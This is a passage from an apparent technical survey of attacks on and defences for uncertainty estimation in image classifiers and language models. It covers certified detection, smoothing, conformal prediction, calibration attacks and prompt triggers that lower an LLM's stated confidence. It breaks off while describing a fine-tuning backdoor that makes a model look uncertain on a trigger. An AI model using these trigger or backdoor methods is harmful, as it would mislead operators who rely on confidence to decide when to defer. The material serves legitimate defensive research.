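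In the last layer, the method finds an upper limit $u_{kl}$ for the lead of each class $k$ over each class $l$, with $u_{kk}=0$. The confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood is then at most

$$\max_k\frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, if no class's logit can exceed another's by more than 0.5, the softmax confidence can't exceed 0.155. If the maximum gap is 5, the limit rises to 0.943, so only very tight bounds are useful.

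Ordinary networks do not have such tight bounds, so Bitterwolf and colleagues developed GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), a training method that penalises high upper bounds on confidence for out-of-distribution images. A GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 provably kept its confidence below 22.7% for one photograph of a chimpanzee under any change of up to 0.01 per pixel.

The guarantees are strong when the familiar images are easy to recognise. With house numbers as the familiar images and CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar ones, GOOD had an ordinary AUROC of 0.997 and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981 for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. The guaranteed AUROC uses the upper limit on confidence for every unfamiliar image and the actual confidence for every familiar one. The network's accuracy was 96.3%, slightly better than a standard network's.

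GOOD is less practical for harder tasks. It needs a shallow network to keep the bounds tight, yet the network still takes up 135 MB. Training on CIFAR-10 starts from an already trained network and takes 900 passes through the data. On CIFAR-100, Meinke and colleagues got accuracies below 25% with the method.

Their own method, ProoD, leaves the classifier unrestricted and puts the guarantee in a small second network. This network estimates the probability $d(x)$ that an image is familiar, and the final probability of class $y$ is

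$$p(y|x)=d(x)\,q(y|x)+\frac{1-d(x)}{K}.$$

The classifier's probability again can't exceed 1, so the confidence is at most $1/K+d(x)(K-1)/K$. If the intervals give an upper bound of 0.3 on $d$ near an image, then with ten classes the confidence there is at most 0.37. The method needs to bound only one number, whereas GOOD has to bound the lead of every class over every other. The second network has five layers and takes up 11 MB, less than a third of what the classifier needs. Its final weights are all negative, so $d$ falls towards zero as the features grow, which lowers confidence far from the training data.

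The table shows their results for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. The animal classifier sorts ImageNet photographs into nine kinds of animal.

| Detector | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.91% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| GOOD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 87.39% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
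| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.99% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.25% | 0.923 | 0.000 | 0 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.16% | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Outlier exposure | Animals | Flowers | 97.10% | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0 |
| ProoD | Animals | Flowers | 97.25% | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For GOOD, it could be anywhere from 0.434 to 0.768. For ProoD, the two figures are nearly equal, so a better attack would achieve little more.

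ProoD is as accurate as outlier exposure and detects unaltered unfamiliar images about as well, but its guarantees are modest. In the CIFAR-10 test, the guaranteed AUROC is barely above chance. On CIFAR-100, the attack makes familiar images look stranger than unfamiliar ones about 80% of the time, and the proof shows only that an attacker can't do better. The small network alone has a guaranteed AUROC of 0.656 in the CIFAR-10 test, but its AUROC without an attack is only 0.726. To keep detection of unaltered images good, Meinke and colleagues raise $d$ for all images, which weakens the guarantee.

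A working detector also needs a confidence threshold for accepting images. Meinke and colleagues report that when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, no current method can prove a useful limit on the share of attacked unfamiliar images that get through. The threshold has to be low enough to accept familiar images with low confidence, and most of the proved upper limits on confidence for unfamiliar images lie above it.

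GOOD and ProoD also cover only false certainty, so an attacker can still make a familiar image look strange.

### Averaging over random noise

A defender can also add random noise to the image many times and combine the resulting scores. This method, randomised smoothing, doesn't require analysing each layer and works with networks of any depth. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the original. This limits how much an attacker can change the combined score.

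If the defender uses the median score and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, moving the input a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ can raise the median to at most the $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ quantile of the original scores, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the attacked median can't exceed about the 69th percentile of the original scores.

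Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, built a detector called ROSS on this idea. It computes an existing detector's score for 25 noisy copies of the image, then takes the median $S$ and the median absolute deviation $m$, which measures how far a typical score lies from the median. The final score, where higher means more familiar, is

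$$\min(\tau,S)+\max(0,S-\tau)\Bigl(1+\frac{0.05}{m}\Bigr).$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the score that 95% of familiar validation images exceed. Images that score above it get a bonus if their scores are stable, on the theory that noise changes the scores of unfamiliar images more. Images that score below it get no bonus, since some very strange images have low but stable scores.

ROSS has no certified bound, and the median alone would hardly provide one at the attack sizes Stoica and colleagues tested. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR image by 2 brightness levels out of 255 moves the image a straight-line distance of about 0.43. With noise of 0.1 on the same 0-to-1 scale, the formula limits the attacked median only to a quantile above 99.999%, which is almost no limit.

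The next table gives the AUROC averaged over several unfamiliar datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images. The attacks try to make unfamiliar images look familiar.

| Noise $\sigma$ | No attack | Change of 2 levels | Change of 4 levels | Change of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
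| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

Without smoothing, the same score falls to 0.035 at 8 levels. More noise helps against strong attacks but makes ordinary detection worse. At $\sigma=0.1$, ROSS does about equally well against attacks that make familiar images look unfamiliar, which GOOD and ProoD do not address. But a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts 46% of unfamiliar images when there is no attack and 88% at 8 levels. The 25 copies require more computation, but a graphics processor can run them in parallel, and in one test the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

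These results call for caution because the attacks in the table target the original detector's score and ignore the smoothing. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averages gradients over the noise, but it was weaker than the standard one. One failed adaptive attack is limited evidence of robustness, especially since Tramèr and colleagues broke another noise-based detector.

Whether the theory behind the stability bonus holds also seems to depend on the dataset. Stability alone had an average AUROC of 0.34 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and 0.38 with ImageNet, so unfamiliar images were usually more stable in both cases. ROSS was at most negligibly better than the plain median on these datasets.

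Meinke and colleagues cite earlier work that used smoothing to obtain certified results for Dirichlet models, the family that includes prior networks. They note that, even without an attack, these models are clearly worse than the best methods at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A system might act alone when the set has one answer and ask a person to decide when it has several.

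The method uses a score $s(x,y)$ for how badly answer $y$ fits input $x$, for example 1 minus the softmax probability of $y$. The defender computes this score for the correct answers to $n$ held-out examples. For an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, and the prediction set for a new input contains every answer with a score of at most $q$. With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. An image with probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog", 0.1 for "fox" and 0.05 for "wolf" then gets the set {cat, dog}.

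The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, as long as the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

An attacker breaks this assumption by altering only the new example. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises "dog" to 0.8, the set becomes {dog}, which is wrong and looks more certain than before.

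Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, restored the guarantee by smoothing the score. They average it over Gaussian noise and apply the inverse of $\Phi$:

$$\tilde s(x,y)=\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[s(x+\delta,y)]\bigr),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

For scores between 0 and 1, a change of length $\varepsilon$ to the input can't move $\tilde s$ by more than $\varepsilon/\sigma$. The defender therefore calibrates on unaltered examples and adds $\varepsilon/\sigma$ to the threshold. If the correct answer's score was below the old threshold before the attack, it is below the new one afterwards.

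The guarantee makes the prediction sets larger. Suppose the smoothed probabilities in the example are the same as the ordinary ones, and the old threshold again corresponds to a probability of 0.2. If $\varepsilon$ is half of $\sigma$, the new threshold corresponds to a probability of about 0.09, and the set for the unaltered image grows to {cat, dog, fox}. If $\varepsilon$ equals $\sigma$, the threshold falls to 0.03 and the set also includes wolf.

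Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a gap in this guarantee. The proof uses the exact average over the noise, which a real system can only estimate from a limited number of samples. When they corrected for the estimation error, the original method gave sets containing every label. They then made the sets smaller by transforming the scores and changing the training.

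Even a valid coverage guarantee does not prevent false doubt, because a set containing every label always contains the right one. An attacker who enlarges the sets can send every case to a human without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also does not apply to unfamiliar images that have no right label. The 90% coverage rate is an average over all inputs, so an attacker who submits only unusually difficult images can get a much higher error rate without altering any of them.

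### Certified calibration

A guarantee on calibration must limit how misleading a model's confidence scores can become across many answers. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) proposed such limits in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. They consider attacks that change the model's confidence but not its predicted class. Smoothing limits each confidence score to a range, and the remaining problem is to find the combination of scores within those ranges that gives the worst calibration.

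This can be done exactly for the Brier score. The squared error is largest when right answers have the lowest possible confidence and wrong answers have the highest. Suppose 100 answers each have a confidence of 0.8 and 80 are right, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. If an attacker can move each confidence by 0.1, the worst case is 0.7 for the right answers and 0.9 for the wrong ones, which raises the score to 0.234.

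The same attack raises the ECE from 0 to 0.42, assuming the two values fall in different bins, because all the answers at 0.7 are now right and all those at 0.9 are wrong. In general, the worst ECE is harder to find because each change can move an answer to another bin and change the gap there. Emde and colleagues state the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it approximately. Their ECE limits are therefore estimates of the worst case and less certain than their limits for the Brier score.

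### Attacks outside the certified limits

A certificate for changes of 0.01 per pixel covers about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, far fewer than the 8 or 16 that Sehwag and colleagues used. Meinke and colleagues report that ProoD keeps some guarantee at 8 levels, although they trained it for smaller changes. But the proofs do not apply to an attacker who rotates the image, puts a sticker on it or chooses a different unfamiliar image.

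These detectors also don't guarantee low confidence on every unfamiliar image. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and whether the confidence bound there is low enough depends on what the network learned from the out-of-distribution images used in training. A network can therefore detect a new kind of image well under ordinary conditions without having a good guarantee for it. A GOOD network trained on handwritten digits separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 0.990, although it had not been trained on letters. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, its guaranteed AUROC for letters was only 0.033, and an actual attack reduced the measured AUROC to 0.538.

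Outside images can also worsen detection if they show the classes the network is trained to recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their outside collection, but it still contained other pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. Penalising high confidence on all outside images therefore made the network less confident about CIFAR-10 images too, and its ordinary AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs was only 0.700. When they applied the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of the outside images, the ordinary AUROC rose to 0.856, but the guaranteed AUROC fell from 0.542 to 0.423.

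Guarantees are even harder to provide for text, because there is no agreed measure of a small change. Replacing "5 mg" with "50 mg" adds one character and may make safe advice dangerous, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning the same. A defender can certify a classifier against a fixed list of synonym swaps, but that guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds a sentence. Defenders can also apply interval bounds or noise to the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. However, most points near a word's numbers don't correspond to any word, and a harmless paraphrase may lie far outside the certified distance.

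## Corrupting confidence while the answers stay the same

An attacker can change a classifier's confidence in its answers without changing any of the answers. Monitoring the system's accuracy will not reveal this, even if the altered confidence causes the system to withhold its right answers and release its wrong ones.

Suppose a classifier gives two right answers with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90, and two wrong ones with scores of 0.60 and 0.55. A user who accepts only the two most confident answers gets 100% accuracy. If an attacker swaps the scores, so that the wrong answers have 0.95 and 0.90, the same user gets 0%. Accuracy over all four answers stays at 50%, and the average confidence stays at 0.75. To notice the attack, the operator would have to compare accuracy at high and low confidence, which requires knowing the right answers.

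### Moving images without crossing a boundary

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack of this kind called ACE (attack on confidence estimation). Softmax confidence reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between the predicted class and its rivals. ACE moves correctly classified images towards the boundary and misclassified ones away from it. If $\kappa(x)$ is the confidence in the predicted class, the altered image is

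$$\tilde x=\begin{cases}x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x\kappa(x)\bigr) & \text{if the prediction is right,}\\ x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x\kappa(x)\bigr) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

If this single step changes the predicted class, the attack halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt fails, it leaves the image unchanged. The changes can be smaller than in an ordinary adversarial attack, which has to push the image across the decision boundary. Partial success also helps the attacker, because the ranking gets worse even if only one wrong answer moves above a right one.

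In the white-box version, the attacker has the network's weights and computes the gradient directly. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the network's labels, not its confidence scores. They compute the gradient on their own substitute networks and query the target to check that its label has not changed.

Both versions require the true label of every image, because the label determines the direction of the step. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks, though another accurate model could supply most of the labels. Some attackers don't need true labels. In Galil and El-Yaniv's example, a company lends only to applicants whom its model approves with high confidence. Someone who wants to bankrupt the company could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal, whether or not the applicant would repay.

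### Softmax, ensembles, dropout and SelectiveNet

The tests used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all possible thresholds. Lower is better. In the four-answer example, accepting one, two, three or four answers gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, so the AURC is 0.21. After the swap it is 0.79. Ordering the answers at random would give an average AURC equal to the overall error rate, which is 0.5 here.

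The table shows white-box results on ImageNet. The changes are per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and confidence score | AURC, no attack | Change of up to 0.0005 | Change of up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50, softmax | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet50s | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 0.090 | 0.377 | 0.625 |
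| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 passes | 0.095 | 0.343 | 0.623 |

ResNet50 gets 24% of the images wrong, so ranking its answers at random would give an AURC of about 0.24. Even the smaller attack made its confidence scores worse than random. Under the larger attack, another network, EfficientNet, still had an overall accuracy of 77.67%, but the 20% of answers it was most confident about were almost all wrong.

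The smaller attack may be hard to carry out in practice. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness level, and ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the image would erase it. The attacker would need to alter the pixel values after the system opens the file. The larger change is about 1.3 levels and could survive.

Ensembles resisted the smaller perturbation better than single networks, and ensembles with more members did better still, but the larger perturbation removed most of this advantage. Dropout offered little protection. At the larger perturbation, the most harmful attack targeted the softmax score from a single forward pass without dropout.

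SelectiveNet has an extra output that learns which cases to reject. A version trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 77.8% of the images, and 0.67% of the accepted answers were wrong. Adversarial changes of up to 0.005 raised that error rate to 8.29%. The network got 6.46% of all images wrong, so accepting every error would give a rate of 8.30% (6.46/77.8). The attack therefore moved nearly all the errors into the accepted group.

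In the black-box tests, the attacker used ten ResNet50s as substitutes for the target network. A change of up to 0.005 raised the AURC of a different ResNet50 to 0.437, but four other architectures reached only 0.185 to 0.237, slightly better than a random order. At 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, all five networks did worse than a random order. An attacker without the weights therefore needs either larger changes or a good guess at the architecture.

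### Making every output look certain

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, pushed the uncertainty of every input in the same direction, so they didn't need true labels. An overconfidence attack lowers uncertainty. For example, software that counts a crowd on surveillance video may undercount in poor light, and an attack that shrinks its stated margin of error would lead the police to trust the count. An underconfidence attack raises uncertainty, which could make a doctor spend time rechecking correct diagnoses. The experiments covered only overconfidence attacks.

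One of their attacks directly minimises the variance among the predictions of an ensemble or of repeated dropout passes. Another, the stabilising attack, raises the average probability of the class $\hat y$ that the model already prefers:

$$\min_{\delta}\;-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}f_s(x+\delta)_{\hat y}\Bigr)$$

Here $f_s$ gives the class probabilities from pass or network $s$. As the average approaches 1, all $S$ predictions must agree, so the variance and entropy fall. On CIFAR-10, the stabilising attack reduced uncertainty more than the attack on variance did, and neither lowered accuracy. The attacker did better by ignoring the uncertainty score, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout, so a defender may gain little by hiding that score or making it hard to optimise.

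Ledda and colleagues found that deep ensembles were the least robust method they tested and dropout the most robust. Some of the evidence is that the attacks left much less variance in ensembles than in networks trained with dropout, but low variance does not in itself mean that a method ranks images badly by uncertainty. A more direct test mixed familiar CIFAR-10 images with perturbed CIFAR-100 images. As the perturbations grew, the methods eventually rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones, and dropout was again the most robust. Ensembles did better in the ACE tests, but those tests compared them with single networks, so the results don't conflict.

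They also attacked image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel and can produce a map of its uncertainty. Uncertainty is normally high along object edges, where the predicted class changes from one pixel to the next. Minimising the variance lowered uncertainty less at the edges than elsewhere. Pushing all pixels towards the most common class, usually the background, lowered it everywhere.

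This second method does change the answer, because it removes objects from the predicted map. A person who compared the map with the photograph might notice the missing objects, but a program that reads only the uncertainty would not detect them. The 2023 paper illustrates these effects with example photographs and gives no average over a dataset.

### Attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured how far such attacks can raise the ECE. They tested four attacks, all of which keep the predicted class:

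- The underconfidence attack reduces the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, like ACE, and so needs the true labels.
- The random confidence attack picks a random target for each image, which produces less extreme scores that carry little information.

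The highest ECE an attacker could reach depends on the accuracy $q$ and the number of classes $K$. At worst, wrong answers have a confidence of 1 and right answers the lowest possible confidence, $1/K$. The gaps are then 1 and $1-1/K$, which gives

$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{K}\Bigr)=1-\frac{q}{K}.$$

For a network with 88.1% accuracy on 100 classes, the limit is 0.991.

The next table gives the ECE after black-box attacks that try random changes and keep those that help. These attacks use the network's confidence scores but not its weights.

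| Attack | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, vision transformer | Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | Traffic signs, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.459 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.549 | 0.399 | 0.454 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.616 | 0.419 | 0.519 |

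Obadinma and colleagues attribute the distance from the theoretical limit to the number of attack steps. Their stopping rule may be another reason, because the underconfidence attack ends once the predicted class leads by less than 0.01, and two classes tied near 0.5 already meet that condition.

The overconfidence attack improved the ECE of both transformers. On CIFAR-100, the transformer was underconfident before the attack, with an average confidence of 88.2% and an accuracy of 93.5%, so raising every score brought the average closer to the accuracy. But the attack also raised the confidence of wrong answers, which made them more likely to pass a threshold, and an operator who watched only the ECE would have seen an improvement.

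Lowering confidence took far fewer queries than raising it. For transformer predictions on CIFAR-100 with a confidence near 0.9, lowering the score by 10 percentage points took 20 queries on average, while raising it by as much took 884. The softmax formula may explain part of the difference. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 means the logits are 2.2 apart. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 requires reducing that gap by 0.8, while raising it to 0.99 requires increasing the gap by 2.4.

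These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues recognised images from the standard version of the black-box attack with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.902 for the underconfidence version and 0.781 for the overconfidence version.

Temperature scaling did not help. Compression scaling, the defence with the best results overall, moves low confidence scores into a higher and narrower range. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it held the ECE after the maximum miscalibration attack to 0.218. It works because an accurate network gets most answers right, so raising low scores usually brings them closer to the truth. But if the scaling preserves the order of the scores, as a simple compression would, the wrong answers stay at the top, and a user who accepts the most confident half of the answers would get the same ones as without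 the defence.

### Whether adversarial training also protects uncertainty

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues argue in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (*Pattern Recognition*, 2026) that special defences are unnecessary. They expect ordinary adversarial training to also make a network's uncertainty harder to manipulate.

They measure vulnerability by the uncertainty span, which is the highest entropy an attacker can produce for an image minus the lowest. ACE, the calibration attacks and the attacks that hide unfamiliar images all raise or lower uncertainty within this span, so a small span limits all of them.

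Their theoretical argument concerns two classes. Suppose an image belongs to class A with a true probability of $z$. With unlimited data, ordinary training teaches the network to output $z$. In adversarial training, an attacker can shift the output $\alpha$ by up to $\beta$ towards the wrong class, so the network minimises

$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$, which is closer to 0.5 than $z$ is. If $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the network outputs 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an overconfidence attack has more room to lower the entropy, because the entropy starts higher. They also note that entropy with two classes is highest at the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder for an underconfidence attack to reach.

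The theorem shows only that adversarial training lowers confidence, and it takes the attacker's strength $\beta$ as given. In the example, an attacker who can shift the output by 0.2 in either direction can raise it from 0.74 to 0.94, above the true probability. The span of outputs the attacker can reach depends on how far training reduces $\beta$, which only experiments can show. The authors describe the theory as a guide and note that it assumes two classes and a training process that reaches equilibrium.

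Their experiments used 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with 8,000 images from each dataset and 150 attack steps. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the average span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920, out of a possible 2.30. That range excludes one network with a span of 0.149, which they consider unreliable because its gradients can mislead the attack. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, the average span ranged from 1.348 to 2.272, out of a possible 6.91.

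Neither test included an ordinary network for comparison, but the segmentation test did. In that test, the average span was 2.64 for the ordinary network and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. However, the two networks also had different architectures, so training may not account for the whole difference.

They also altered unfamiliar images to make them look familiar to six of the CIFAR-10 networks. For CIFAR-100 images from ten new classes, the AUROC was between 0.816 and 0.840 before the attack. An attack of 8 levels lowered it to between 0.642 and 0.676 for five of the networks, and to 0.348 for the sixth. For handwritten digits, all six stayed above 0.5, though one was only at 0.602 before the attack. The authors say the networks deteriorated but, unlike undefended networks, did not fail completely. For the sixth network, however, the attack reversed the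 ranking of the CIFAR-100 images.

Earlier results partly support the argument. Galil and El-Yaniv reported no significant benefit from adversarial training, though in their white-box test it halved the AURC from 0.292 to 0.145 under a change of 0.0005. The benefit had disappeared at 0.005. They tested only one network, and its adversarial training was meant to improve recognition of ordinary images, so this is weak evidence against networks trained for robustness. Obadinma and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the ECE of ResNet-50 after the maximum miscalibration attack from 0.419 to 0.160 on traffic signs and from 0.606 to 0.431 on CIFAR-100, where it also reduced accuracy from 88% to 79%.

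Adversarial training also makes networks underconfident when nobody is attacking them. One of the RobustBench networks classifies 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its confidence is on average about 27 percentage points too low. With a threshold chosen for a well-calibrated network, it would defer many cases it could have answered correctly. Obadinma and colleagues found an ECE of between 0.137 and 0.190 for three RobustBench networks on CIFAR-100 before any attack, and judged them unsuitable for tasks that need good calibration. Temperature scaling could raise the average confidence by enlarging the gaps between the logits, but this would also enlarge any gap an attacker creates.

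The RobustBench results cover small, gradient-based changes to the input and networks whose uncertainty is the entropy of a single prediction. They don't cover uncertainty measured by disagreement within an ensemble or between dropout passes. A small span also doesn't limit how far a model's owner can lower confidence through training, or how far a prompt can change the confidence expressed in a language model's text.

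## Manipulating the confidence of language models from outside

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so it doesn't give a single probability for an answer. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Developers have to build a confidence score from other signals, and outsiders can manipulate each signal in a different way.

### Three signals and how outsiders reach them

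The first signal is the probability of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.73. Another common measure is perplexity,

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Bigr),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ the probability of each. It is 1.41 in this example and would be 1 if the model were certain of every token. An outsider can change these probabilities by altering the prompt or an image that comes with it, or by fine-tuning the model on chosen examples and then passing it on.

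The second signal is agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt. One false sentence in that prompt can therefore lead the model to give the same wrong answer every time.

Verbalised confidence is the easiest of the three to attack by trial and error, because the attacker can read the number in each reply and see whether the last change moved it, without access to the model's weights or token probabilities.

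Attacks on text swap whole words or letters, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. They use other limits to keep the new text close to the original, such as a minimum score for similarity of meaning.

### Attacks on verbalised confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on three sets of questions, one of them medical, and ran smaller checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

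The experiments used four methods to get a confidence estimate from the model. The model gave an answer and a percentage immediately, gave both after reasoning, or rated each step of its reasoning before giving an overall percentage. In the fourth method, the system sampled several reasoned replies and averaged their percentages.

Every attack tried to lower the stated confidence $C$ while keeping the altered prompt $\hat x$ similar in meaning to the original $x$:

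$$\min_{\hat x}\,C(\hat x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(x,\hat x)>\tau$$

Four of the attacks edit the prompt. Two delete one word at a time to find the words that most affect the confidence, then replace those words with synonyms or misspellings. The other two try random edits. One uses common typos, and the other uses word substitutions, swaps and deletions.

Two further attacks look for a trigger, a string of words that lowers confidence whatever the question. The attacker adds it to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. A genetic algorithm starts with random strings drawn from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. It measures how far each string lowers the average confidence, combines the best ones, replaces some of their words at random and repeats. The second attack also rephrases the triggers to read like natural sentences. Finding a trigger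 takes many queries, but the attacker can then reuse it.

The table gives averages over all the datasets and ways of asking. The first two rows also average over the two main models. The last two rows are a control, in which Obadinma and Zhu added random words about confidence without optimising them.

| Attack | Drop in confidence (percentage points) | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
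|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for the most important words | 5.8 | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random word edits | 7.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Trigger, Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Trigger, GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 6.9% | 26.2% |
| Natural-sounding trigger, Llama-3-8B | 3.4 | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| Natural-sounding trigger, GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 6.5% | 25.9% |
| Random words, Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45.2% | 62.0% |
| Random words, GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 5.9% | 20.6% |

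The average drops are modest because the attacks had no effect on many prompts. When an edit to the question did lower confidence, the average drop was nearly 20 points, enough to take an answer from 90% to about 70%, below a threshold of 80%. The largest average drop in any test was 29.5 points, for a trigger used on Llama-3-8B when the model reasoned first. The newer models were no safer from edits to the question. On GPT-4o, the synonym-and-misspelling attack lowered confidence for 46.7% of questions, and the average drop across all questions was 6.6 points.

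The changed answers are weaker evidence of a successful attack. Random words changed 45.2% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers while hardly affecting its confidence, so the optimised trigger accounts for only part of the 55.9%. Obadinma and Zhu also report that attacks changed up to 100% of initially correct answers. In one of the tests behind that figure, the four editing attacks had rates of 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 100%. All four are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the model initially answered only seven of the 200 questions correctly.

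The way the model was asked for its confidence affected the results more than the choice of attack did. With random word edits, GPT-3.5's average confidence on one dataset fell from 94.1% to 93.4% when it gave a percentage straight away. On another dataset, where the model rated its confidence in each step, the average fell from 85.5% to 66.9%. Averaging confidence over several replies did not reliably protect against the attacks. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B's averaged confidence fell from 89.9% to 74.3% under the synonym attack.

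Resistance to these attacks is not necessarily a good sign. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted the words of a question one by one, most important first, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone, while the answers changed more and more often. The stated confidence apparently depended little on whether the question was answerable, so a threshold on it would be a poor safeguard even without an attacker. By contrast, phrases that asked the model to state its confidence differently caused very large shifts, so an attacker who can add an instruction may not need to optimise anything.

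All the attacks create false doubt by lowering confidence. Obadinma and Zhu say attacks could also raise confidence, but have less room to do so because the models already state high confidence. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence would pass most thresholds without an attack.

They tested four defences against the natural-sounding triggers. One paraphrases the prompt before the model sees it, and another, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt. Both changed the model's confidence even when there was no attack. Paraphrasing raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence on one dataset by 24.8 points without a trigger, and SmoothLLM changed the model's confidence on at least 71.5% of unattacked prompts in every test on that model. The other two defences were filters, one of which looks for text with unusually high perplexity. In most cases, they let through the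 majority of the prompts on which the trigger had lowered the model's confidence. The attacker had not adapted the triggers to any of these defences.

### A backdoor that makes the model look uncertain

Someone who supplies a fine-tuned model can plant the manipulation in its weights. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor that makes a language model look uncertain when the prompt contains a trigger. (This is a different group from the Zeng and colleagues who poisoned image classifiers.)

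The attack fine-tuned the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 from each of four datasets, with a trigger in half of them. The trigger was a short string, a change to the phrase that introduces the answer, or a rewording in Shakespearean style. Before fine-tuning, the model answered every question and its answers became the labels, so the attacker does not need to know the correct ones.

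Fine-tuning minimises

$$\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(U\,\|\,P\bigr)-\log P(y),$$

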